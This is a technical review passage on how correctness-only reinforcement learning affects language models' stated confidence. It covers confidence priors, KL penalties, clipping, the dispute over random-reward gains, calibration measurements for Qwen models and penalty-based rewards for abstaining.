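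### The report a model starts with

If nothing moves the report, it stays where it was before reinforcement learning began, so the confidence prior, meaning the confidence a model tends to state before that training, matters a great deal. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* measured this prior by sampling ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics training questions. In all three models, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. Most reports fell on a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

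A model like this is overconfident on hard questions before correctness-only training. The simplest prediction is that it will still be overconfident afterwards, because a flat reward does not correct it. Its overconfidence can still shrink if its accuracy improves. If a model always reports 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, its overconfidence falls from 45 percentage points to 20.

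Many developers add a penalty for leaving the starting model, usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current probabilities and the original ones. It has a simple effect on a flat report. If ρ_i is the original probability of value i and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π_i ∝ ρ_i·exp(u_i/β).

When all the u_i are equal, the exponential is the same for every value and π_i = ρ_i. The confidence prior is now the unique optimum. Even a very weak penalty gives this optimum, because a flat reward does not counteract it. An entropy bonus would also give a unique optimum, but a useless one in which the model states every confidence value equally often.

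The penalty limits change much less where rewards differ. If two kinds of response start out equally likely and one earns 1 point more, a penalty with β = 0.1 leaves odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the better one. More generally, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that for any fixed penalty of this kind, a large enough reward gap puts nearly all the probability on one solution strategy. So the penalty can keep the confidence report from changing while the reasoning before it changes a lot.

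In practice, a weak penalty may constrain the report only loosely, because other influences on the report can outweigh it in the meantime. Often there is no penalty at all. Chen and colleagues, for example, set it to zero in their experiments.

### Clipping

The zero average also assumes that the algorithm follows the gradient of the expected reward, which GRPO and PPO do only approximately. Both usually take several steps on the same batch of responses, so after the first step the model being updated differs slightly from the one that generated them. To limit this difference, both algorithms track the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. With the common clipping range of 0.2, they stop reinforcing a token once its ratio rises above 1.2 and stop suppressing it once its ratio falls below 0.8.

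These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit, because even at 100% the ratio is only 1.11, while a token with a probability of 5% reaches it at 6%. The upper limit can therefore stop a run of good luck from raising a rare token's probability further, but not a common token's. The lower limit has roughly the opposite effect, because it stops a run of bad luck from lowering a rare token's probability further.

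In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied which of the two effects is larger. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with coin-flip rewards, so no response was better than any other. Entropy fell when both limits were 0.2. It fell further with a stricter upper limit and rose with a stricter lower one.

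They also ran a matched test with real rewards on Qwen2.5-3B. After one ordinary update, they copied the model and optimizer state, then changed only the clipping in the second update. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. These changes are tiny, but they come from a single update and their signs match the theory.

The direction in which entropy moves depends on how lopsided the model's token probabilities are. In responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the share of positions where a single token had at least 90% of the probability rose from 78% before training to 92% after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues instead trained a network with random weights, whose probabilities were nearly uniform, entropy stayed constant to within about 0.00006.

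Stated confidence is lopsided in this way, so clipping should make a model's most common confidence value even more common. This is an inference, because the experiments measured the entropy of all tokens together and not of confidence reports separately. The prediction is also more about the spread of the reports than their level. If a model's most common value were 60%, the same mechanism would produce more reports of 60%. Clipping raises confidence only if the model's prior already favours high values.

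### The dispute over random rewards

A coin-flip reward is the same on average whatever the model writes, just as a correctness-only reward does not depend on the confidence the model reports. Training on coin-flip rewards is therefore a good test of what training does without a signal, and the results have been surprising.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 with 50% probability, regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Training on correct labels raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

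The Qwen model was unusual in that it wrote out Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, though it had no way to run the code. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. After training on the various rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, which amplified a behavior that was already common and happened to correlate with right answers.

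The habit can't explain the whole gain, though. If the two success rates had stayed fixed, raising the share from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would have added 11 or 12. The reported gain was nearly twice that. Either the model also got better within each kind of answer, or something else contributed.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, in the 2025 essay *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, compared four algorithms on the same model. Under random rewards, RLOO and REBEL, which follow the gradient of the expected reward more faithfully, left accuracy flat, while PPO and GRPO changed it considerably. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. The researchers then tested a problem without language, a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, but REINFORCE, the plain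 policy-gradient method, did not. This test is probably the closest published analogue of a model choosing between two confidence values under a flat reward.

Chen and colleagues dispute the role of clipping in the accuracy gains. They copied most of the original settings and found that clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. Accuracy often rose when they turned clipping off and sometimes fell when they left it on. By their estimate, the ordinary noisy part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. They did find that entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The rise fits their result about skewed starts, since the model's token probabilities were very uneven.

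Such a small term can matter for entropy because a bias adds up from step to step, while noise partly cancels. As a rough guide, a push one seventeenth the size of the noise, always in the same direction, matches the accumulated noise after 17², or about 290, steps, and the runs in *Spurious Rewards* lasted 300.

Chen and colleagues propose that when coin flips replace real grades, accuracy improves more in stronger models. They calculate how much advantage the right responses in a group lose. With 16 responses, the expected loss is 4 units if 8 of them are right and 1.75 if 14 are. This helps explain why the accuracy of stronger models fluctuates less. However, the expected loss equals all the advantage the right responses would have had with real grades, so none is left to raise accuracy on average.

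Another explanation is contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) attributes the gains to Qwen2.5 having already seen the test questions during pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, accurate rewards gave steady improvement and random ones did not. Chen and colleagues answer that a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also gained under random rewards, rising from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping before its training broke down. But they also say that the models it was built from show contamination on the same test, which weakens this evidence. Their better evidence is that a smaller Qwen model, possibly contaminated too, gained less.

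In an online critique of several such results, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that the gains look large because researchers measured them from baselines that were too low. If so, some of the improvement would come from learning to answer in the expected format. *Mirage or Method* proposes more generally that such odd results appear when the pretrained model can already do the task given enough attempts.

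The experiments also differ in ways that make them hard to compare. Oertell and colleagues used one fifth of the learning rate in *Spurious Rewards*, half the batch size, different training questions and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. Chen and colleagues told the model to put its answer in a box, and *Spurious Rewards* did not. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) still treat the question as open. They include another result that points away from large gains. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had flipped rewards, but learned nothing when half did.

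This dispute is mostly about why accuracy rose, so much of it doesn't matter for confidence reports. Researchers agree more that clipped training lowers entropy even when the reward carries no information, which Park and colleagues saw in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. The training algorithm can therefore change what a model writes in a consistent way even when the reward is flat.

### Must the best policy be a single response?

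Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, call overconfidence a structural consequence of the correctness-only objective. Their Proposition 4.1 is that, without an entropy bonus, any policy that maximizes expected accuracy must put all its probability on one response.

The proof uses linear programming. Expected accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of the right responses, so it is a linear function of the policy. The possible policies form a simplex, and each corner of the simplex is a policy that gives all the probability to one response. A linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner, so one policy that maximizes expected accuracy gives a single right response with probability 1.

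The last step is wrong because the theorem guarantees that at least one corner is optimal but doesn't rule out other optima. If two corners are both optimal, so is every point on the line between them. For example, if a problem has two right solutions, a model that writes each one half the time is always right, and so is a model that always writes the first. The proposition holds only if exactly one response is right.

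Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every policy that puts all its probability on right responses is optimal, however it divides the probability among them. When a model also states its confidence, ties are unavoidable, because a right answer followed by "60%" gets the same reward as the same answer followed by "95%". If the model uses whole percentages from 0% to 100%, each question has at least 101 optimal responses, and any mixture of them is also optimal.

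Even if the proposition were true, it would not show that models become overconfident in what they say. Ma and colleagues define confidence here by the probability of the response, and a model could give a probability of 1 to a single response that ends with "confidence: 60%". If the model is always right on its training questions, high confidence on those questions is also accurate. Overconfidence would arise on new questions, where Ma and colleagues argue that outputs stay nearly certain although accuracy falls. That seems plausible for token probability, but it is an argument about generalization rather than the optimum.

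They report that average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during GRPO training in their experiments. An error in the proof doesn't affect that result, but it does mean that the explanation for the rise has to come from the training process.

Lochab and colleagues describe such a process. Suppose a model writes right solution A with a probability of 0.4, right solution B with 0.2, and wrong solutions the rest of the time, and each solution has its own logit. The average reward J is 0.6. The gradient formula gives 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16 for A's logit and 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08 for B's. Both solutions are equally good, but A's logit rises twice as fast because the model produces A twice as often, so the odds of A over B grow. A rare solution may also not be sampled at all. With groups of 16 samples, a solution with a probability of 0.5% appears in only about 8% of groups and gets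 no reinforcement in the rest.

The push weakens as J approaches 1, and there is no update when every response in a group is right. Training can therefore stop anywhere between an even mixture and complete collapse. In a small simulation with three right options, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO concentrated on the option that was most likely at the start. When all the options began equally likely, chance determined which one it concentrated on.

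They also trained three models with an added term in the objective that favours an even spread over right solutions. On a 2024 competition exam, the share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts rose by up to 10 points, and accuracy on single attempts stayed competitive with GRPO. One would expect this if mixtures are about as good as single responses and ordinary training fails to find them.

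Huang and colleagues found a more severe version in long training runs. Accuracy improved and then dropped abruptly in two model families and with five training recipes, two of which penalized moving away from the starting model. They prove that probability concentrates on one strategy under certain assumptions about learning rate, response length and clipping. The proof concerns what the algorithms do over time, so it is consistent with Lochab and colleagues' view that the cause is in the training process.

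### Parameters shared with the answer

The example with solutions A and B seems to contradict the zero-gradient result. If A is "right answer, 95%" and B is "right answer, 80%", their rewards are equal, yet by the same calculation training favours the more common report. The results differ because each complete response in the example has its own logit, whereas in the zero-gradient case the model first chose an answer and then, with separate logits, a confidence.

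With one logit per complete response, the model can't make the right answer more likely without also changing the reports attached to it. Raising the logit of "right answer, 95%" is the most effective way to get more right answers, because that response is already the most common. This also makes the 95% report more common after right answers. Among wrong answers, training suppresses the most common response the most. In this toy model, reports therefore become less varied after right answers and more varied after wrong ones, which is not the same as general overconfidence.

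A language model is somewhere between these two cases. It produces its confidence report after its answer, so the confidence tokens contribute nothing to the average update. But the same parameters produce all the tokens, and the updates that improve the reasoning and the answer do not average to zero, so they may change the report as a side effect.

Huang and colleagues calculate such side effects by taking the inner product of the gradients of two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. Reinforcing one response makes the other more likely if the inner product is positive and less likely if it is negative. On MATH-500 problems, they found strong positive links between responses that used the same solution method, and weak or negative links between responses that used different methods.

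One could do the same calculation for the tokens of an answer and the words "confidence: 95%", and the result could plausibly be positive. A correctness-only reward pushes up the token probability of the answer, and if some of the same internal features also affect stated confidence, that would rise too. But Zhang and colleagues found little agreement between token probability and stated confidence, so the link may be weak, and its strength probably varies between models.

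### What would make a model overconfident

A flat reward does not determine the confidence report. The report may stay where it was, drift, or shift with changes elsewhere in the network, and the reward is the same in each case. So an explanation of how correctness-only training would cause overconfidence has to include something besides the flat reward.

The confidence prior has the most direct evidence, since all three measured models tended to report high confidence before training. It explains why overconfidence would persist, but not why it would grow. Clipping has the next most direct evidence. Experiments on several model families support its effect on entropy, and combined with a high prior it would make a model's most common high value even more common. Nobody in the random-reward dispute tested clipping's effect on confidence reports. The evidence for an effect from shared parameters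 is indirect, and that effect could raise or lower confidence. Sampling noise can change reports, but there is no reason to expect it to move them in the same direction in every run. A KL penalty counteracts all of these changes, so it helps preserve any overconfidence the model had before training.

Researchers should be able to tell these causes apart. They could leave the confidence tokens out of the update, which on average removes no reward signal. If stated confidence still rose after identical answers and reasoning, shared parameters would be the likely cause. If it stopped rising, the confidence tokens' own updates would be the cause, and turning off the upper clipping limit would show how much of the rise came from clipping. Either case would require several random seeds, because confidence could drift upward by chance in a single run.

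## Measuring what correctness-only training did to stated confidence

After training with a correctness-only reward, models usually state higher confidence than before, and some state close to 100% on nearly every question. Four groups of researchers have measured this on models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. On questions like those in training, accuracy mostly rose faster than confidence, so ECE fell even when the reports became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On harder or unfamiliar questions, accuracy rose less, and ECE sometimes got worse.

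Knowing the mean confidence makes these results easier to follow, but most of the papers don't report it. It can't be higher than accuracy plus ECE, because ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, which is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy. It equals that sum if the model isn't underconfident in any bin, which is probably close to true for models this overconfident.

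### Earlier evidence from preference training

The worry that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident predates RLVR. Researchers still cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence for it, but the report is weak evidence about what a correctness-only reward does to stated confidence. Its two calibration plots, for a subset of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, show that GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The plots use the token probability of the answer letter, and the post-training relied heavily on a reward model that predicts human preferences.

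A reward model can also reward confident wording directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that reward models tend to score a response higher when it states high confidence, whatever the quality of the response. As a scoring rule for confidence, such a reward is improper rather than flat, and training on it should raise stated confidence because high confidence earns more.

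However, preference training doesn't necessarily damage stated confidence as much as token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that several models trained on human preferences had better-calibrated stated confidence than token probabilities. A plot of token probabilities like GPT-4's could therefore look bad for a model whose stated confidence is reasonable.

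### Asking for confidence only at the test

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from a modified HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

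| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |

A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The model had exactly these figures after training on HotpotQA. The same check works for the other datasets, where the model was wrong 46% of the time. So the trained model apparently stated 100%, or very close to it, on almost every question.

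Before training, the model's mean confidence was at most 93% on both sets of questions. On HotpotQA, confidence therefore rose by about 7 points and accuracy by 23, which narrowed the gap between them by 16 points. The gap narrowed because more of the model's answers were correct, not because its confidence reports improved. On the other datasets, confidence rose by about as much but accuracy barely changed, so ECE rose by 6 points.

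Because nearly every report was 100%, ECE depended almost entirely on accuracy. It could therefore improve as accuracy rose, even though the reports no longer ranked right answers above wrong ones. Little ranking ability was lost in this experiment, since the untrained model's AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance.

A second run, on 15,000 mathematics problems, had a similar result. ECE on mathematics tests fell from 0.39 to 0.26. AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.47, so confidence was, if anything, slightly higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

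These runs do not directly test a flat reward, though, because the correctness-only model wrote only its reasoning and answer during training. The researchers asked for its confidence only during evaluation. Training had no confidence tokens to reinforce, so the rise must have come from changes in the reasoning or in parameters that the confidence report shares with the answer. The response format could also explain part of the rise. Because the model gave no confidence statements during training, it may default to 100% when a prompt asks for one.

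### Stating confidence throughout training

Tan and colleagues tested this more directly by having their models state a confidence from 0 to 100 in every response during training, including in the runs with a correctness-only reward. Each response had four parts: reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might make the answer wrong, and the confidence number. The training update covered all four. A bonus for correct formatting was the same for any whole number in the range. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had linked to overconfidence in 2025. Because the confidence number came after the answer and did not affect the reward, the average update to the confidence tokens should have been zero.

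The prompt complicates the test because it told the models that their score depended on their confidence as well as their answers. This was true for the study's other rewards but not for the correctness-only reward. The prompt was the same before and after training, so it can't explain a change on its own, but it may have influenced what the models wrote in their analysis of the answer.

The table compares each model just before and after correctness-only training. The "before" figures for Qwen2.5-3B come after a short round of fine-tuning on about 1,000 of its own responses, which taught it the output format. Mean confidence is calculated from the published accuracy and calibration bias, which is accuracy minus mean confidence.

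| Model and questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, BigMath | 25% → 67% | 95% → 99% | 0.70 → 0.32 | 0.60 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DeepMath | 16% → 42% | 93% → 99% | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 44% → 66% | 90% → 99% | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.60 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, modified HotpotQA | 28% → 42% | 81% → 97% | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.65 → 0.53 |
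| Qwen3-4B, modified HotpotQA | 31% → 44% | 75% → 81% | 0.43 → 0.38 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepMath | 33% → 45% | 86% → 91% | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.68 → 0.72 |

The DeepMath result for Qwen3-4B deserves little weight. Many responses in that set of runs broke the required format, and the same model reached at least 70% accuracy with several other rewards.

Mean confidence rose in all six runs. If confidence were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, all six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time. The runs share two starting models, so they aren't fully independent, but something systematic probably pushed confidence up. Clipping or shared parameters could have caused the rise, and the experiment can't show which. With a Brier term added to the reward, the same reinforcement learning on BigMath ended with well-calibrated confidence (an ECE of 0.02).

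The modified HotpotQA is the most informative dataset here because the researchers controlled what made a question hard. They removed two irrelevant paragraphs from the easy questions, one relevant and one irrelevant paragraph from the medium ones, and both relevant paragraphs from the hard ones. On a hard question the model must rely on what it learned in pretraining, so its confidence should drop.

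| Model and difficulty | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, easy | 44% → 63% | 91% → 99% | 0.59 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, medium | 27% → 43% | 81% → 97% | 0.62 → 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, hard | 12% → 21% | 72% → 94% | 0.65 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B, easy | 54% → 67% | 95% → 94% | 0.59 → 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B, medium | 29% → 43% | 73% → 80% | 0.71 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard | 11% → 21% | 57% → 70% | 0.80 → 0.73 |

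Before training, Qwen2.5-3B's confidence responded somewhat to the missing paragraphs, averaging 19 points lower on hard questions than on easy ones. After training, that difference was only 5 points, although the difference in accuracy had grown from 32 to 42 points. On the hard questions, confidence rose by 23 points, more than the 9-point gain in accuracy could justify, and ECE rose from 0.60 to 0.74.

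Qwen3-4B kept much more of its ability to tell hard questions from easy ones than Qwen2.5-3B did. Its confidence was still 24 points lower on hard questions, down from 38. The difference between the models may be due to training length, because Qwen3-4B trained for 200 steps on this dataset and Qwen2.5-3B for 500. After a longer run, Qwen3-4B might also have reported about the same confidence on easy and hard questions.

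This is the best evidence so far that stated confidence tends to rise under a flat reward, and it shows that a developer can't count on such a reward to leave confidence unchanged. It is consistent with the result that the average update to the confidence tokens is zero, since that result doesn't rule out other causes of the rise.

### Two studies of Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for about 120 steps on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics questions. They turned off the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before responding. They report that its mean confidence rose to above 0.98 and its error from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. A reader could easily mistake both figures for measures of stated confidence.

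The error figures are almost certainly for token probability, because 0.312 and 0.362 are the token-probability averages over five mathematics benchmarks in the main results table. (The text attributes them to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, but the table has 0.431 and 0.505 for that exam.) For stated confidence, the same error fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

The published values for positive calibration error also don't match the paper's definition, which is the part of ECE that comes from bins where confidence is higher than accuracy. By that definition it should never exceed ECE, yet the paper reports 0.362 alongside an ECE of 0.248. The paper must have used some other weighting, perhaps an average over the overconfident bins alone. Such an average can rise while the total error falls, if fewer answers are overconfident but those that remain are further off.

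It is unclear how the rise in mean confidence to above 0.98 was measured. On the 2024 AIME, mean confidence after training can't have reached 0.98, because it can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, which is 0.80 for token probability and 0.92 for stated confidence. The curve may come from the training questions or from a different way of calculating token probability. Either way, it isn't good evidence about stated confidence on that exam.

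*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the September 2026 paper that measured the confidence prior, trained the same model on the same source of questions. It used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and prompted the model to write out its reasoning before answering. It tested on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks of general knowledge, reading and reasoning.

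| Source and measurement | Accuracy | Accuracy plus ECE | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics, stated confidence | 46% → 57% | 90% → 95% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics, token probability | 49% → 60% | 80% → 85% | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, mathematics, stated confidence | 59% → 64% | 94% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
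| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, other subjects, stated confidence | 45% → 44% | 92% → 95% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |

In both studies, stated confidence rose by a few points and ECE fell on mathematics, but the AUROC results differed. AUROC fell on all five of Ma and colleagues' benchmarks. On MATH-500, which both studies used, it fell from 0.57 to 0.48 in their study and rose from 0.65 to 0.68 in the other. The loss of ranking ability in Qwen2.5-3B therefore does not happen in every model. The studies differed in thinking mode, prompt and algorithm, any of which could explain the different results.

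Most of the rise in ECE on other subjects, from 0.47 to 0.52, comes from one benchmark, though the overall rise resembles the pattern that Damani and colleagues found. On LiveBench Reasoning, a set of logic puzzles and similar tasks, accuracy dropped from 53% to 29% and ECE rose from 0.41 to 0.65. Accuracy plus ECE stayed at about 94%, so the model was roughly as confident as before, even though its answers were much less accurate. Over the other seven benchmarks, ECE rose by less than 0.02, from about 0.48 to 0.50.

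Training made the model worse at this type of question, but its stated confidence didn't fall. Although this differs from a rise in confidence, it may be just as bad for users, who can't tell from the stated confidence that the model's answers to these questions have become less reliable.

### Evidence on the other side

ECE fell after correctness-only training in nine of the ten comparisons above that used stated confidence and questions like those in training. This improvement is real but limited. Someone who relies on a stated confidence of 99% will be misled less often if the model is right 67% of the time than if it is right 25% of the time, but the reports don't help that person decide which answers to check.

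Long reasoning also seems to help models state their confidence accurately. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with counterparts that don't reason at length, on six datasets. The reasoning models had better-calibrated confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to habits such as trying other approaches and backtracking. Models without reasoning training also improved when examples in the prompt led them to do the same.

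This answers a different question from the experiments on correctness-only training, so it need not contradict them. Yoon and colleagues compared ways of answering, and some of their reasoning models had learned from another model's worked solutions, not only from a correctness reward. Reasoning could well give a model useful evidence about its own answer while the reward gives it no incentive to report that evidence. Damani and colleagues cite the study as one possible reason their own calibration training works. But reasoning doesn't remove the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* cites 2025 work by Mei and colleagues in which reasoning models often remained overconfident in wrong answers.

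It is unclear how far these results carry over to the leading models of 2026, which are much larger and have gone through several kinds of training with different rewards. Measuring a finished model's calibration can't separate the effect of one reward from the effects of the others. To isolate the effect of correctness-only training, a developer would have to test the model immediately before and after that stage. The Qwen3 models in these experiments had already been through post-training when the researchers started, so even the "before" measurements reflect earlier training.

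### How to judge a trained model

Developers can use the following procedure to measure how training with a correctness-only reward, or any other reward, affected a model's stated confidence.

1. Test the starting model too, with the same questions, prompt, output format and sampling settings. The format alone can matter more than the training. Before any training, Qwen2.5-3B got 25% of BigMath right when it had to answer in the JSON format and 56% in an XML format, according to Tan and colleagues. It stated about 95% confidence in both, so its ECE was 0.70 in one and 0.39 in the other. Correctness-only training ended at 0.32, which is a huge improvement over one baseline and a modest one over the other. Decide in advance what to do with responses that lack a valid number. Tan and colleagues asked the model again, which is better than dropping those responses, because a model may fail to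 finish mostly on hard questions.

2. Report accuracy, mean confidence and AUROC next to ECE. Accuracy and mean confidence make it clear which of the two closed the gap. The Brier score is worth comparing with that of a constant forecast. After correctness-only training on BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B had a Brier score of 0.32, while stating its overall accuracy of 67% every time would have scored 0.22. It also helps to calculate AUROC separately for easy and hard questions, because a model can get a good overall figure merely by recognizing which questions are hard. The trained Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.74 on the whole of the modified HotpotQA but only 0.61 on the easy questions. If a model is almost always right or almost always wrong, AUROC depends on a handful of answers and means little.

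3. Count the distinct confidence values, and note what share of the responses has the most common one. If 97% of responses state the same number, the model is hardly reporting anything, whatever its ECE. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, one model trained with a calibration reward had an ECE of 0.02 but an AUROC of only 0.59, because its reports clustered around its overall accuracy. It is also useful to sample several responses to the same question and see whether the confidence varies between them. Variety isn't enough by itself, since a model that states random numbers has plenty of it, so this count only makes sense together with AUROC.

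4. Include questions that are harder than the training questions, and questions on other subjects. After correctness-only training on BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B had an ECE of 0.04 on the easiest third of the test questions and 0.66 on the hardest third. Its mean confidence was 99% on both. A test with only easy questions would have passed it as well calibrated. Removing information from a question is an especially clean test, because the developer knows that accuracy should fall and can see whether confidence follows. On unfamiliar subjects, check whether accuracy has changed before blaming a higher ECE on confidence, as the LiveBench result shows.

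5. Repeat the training with several random seeds. Sampling more responses per question makes the measurement of one trained model more precise, but it can't reveal how much another run would have differed. If only chance moved the confidence, three runs would all drift the same way a quarter of the time, and six runs about 3% of the time. Six is expensive for a large model, but it is affordable for a small one, and a small model is enough to find out whether a particular reward and training recipe tend to push confidence up.

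## Rewards for saying "I don't know" and for admitting mistakes

A penalty for wrong answers can make it worthwhile for a model to say "I don't know". The model's choice between answering and abstaining then shows only whether its chance of being right is above or below a threshold. Such a reward is weakly proper for the probability itself, because all reports on the same side of the threshold earn the same reward. Averaging over many thresholds removes these ties and makes the reward strictly proper. Rewards for honest admissions in ordinary words can have similar ties, which are harder to find because there is no formula to check.

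### Why guessing pays

A correctness-only reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so abstaining never scores higher than guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining if there are finitely many plausible answers and at least one is right. The answers' chances of being right add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance above zero. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday still earns about 0.003 on average by naming a date.

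The same incentive affects how developers choose between models. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair response that contains factual errors. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns of the table below apply a penalty to the published percentages.

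| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 | −2.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 | −0.46 |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt explained that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini had been less accurate because it abstained, rather than because it knew less.

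### A penalty with a threshold

The proposed remedy has a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so a model should answer only in the first case. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points.

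| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Score for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 | 0 | Answer |
| 0.99 | 0.99 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.96 | 0 | Answer |

(The preprint of this work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. It also has an inequality the wrong way round where it describes the ideal behaviour, so that the model abstains when its confidence is above the threshold.)

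Giving 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, because these scores are the old ones multiplied by 1 − t, with t added. GRPO's advantages don't change either, as long as every response in a group has the same threshold. Suppose a group contains two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, with t = 0.75. Both scoring rules give advantages of +0.76 for each right answer, −1.68 for the wrong one and +0.15 for the abstention. The advantages of the three answers average −0.05, so this update favours abstaining, which is correct because only two of the three answers were right, below the 75% threshold.

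The model's choice to answer or say "I don't know" can be treated as a report about p. A model with a 0.80 chance of being right and a model with a 0.99 chance both do best to answer, so we can't tell them apart by their choices. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence they state. The second model earns more on average, but only because it is right more often. The curve of honest scores is zero up to t and then rises in a straight line to 1, so it has two straight segments, one on each side of the threshold. The correctness-only reward is the case t = 0, where only the rising line is left.

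A single threshold may be enough for a user who would act on any answer at least 75% likely to be right. It is no use to someone who needs 95%, because the model has the same incentive to answer whether it is 80% or 99% confident.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and earlier versions of the American SAT used them. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in each question's prompt, which they call an open rubric. The best response then depends on the stated confidence threshold. A model can in principle give the best response at every threshold, an ability the preprint calls *behavioral calibration*. Researchers can test for it by comparing right answers, wrong answers and abstentions across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

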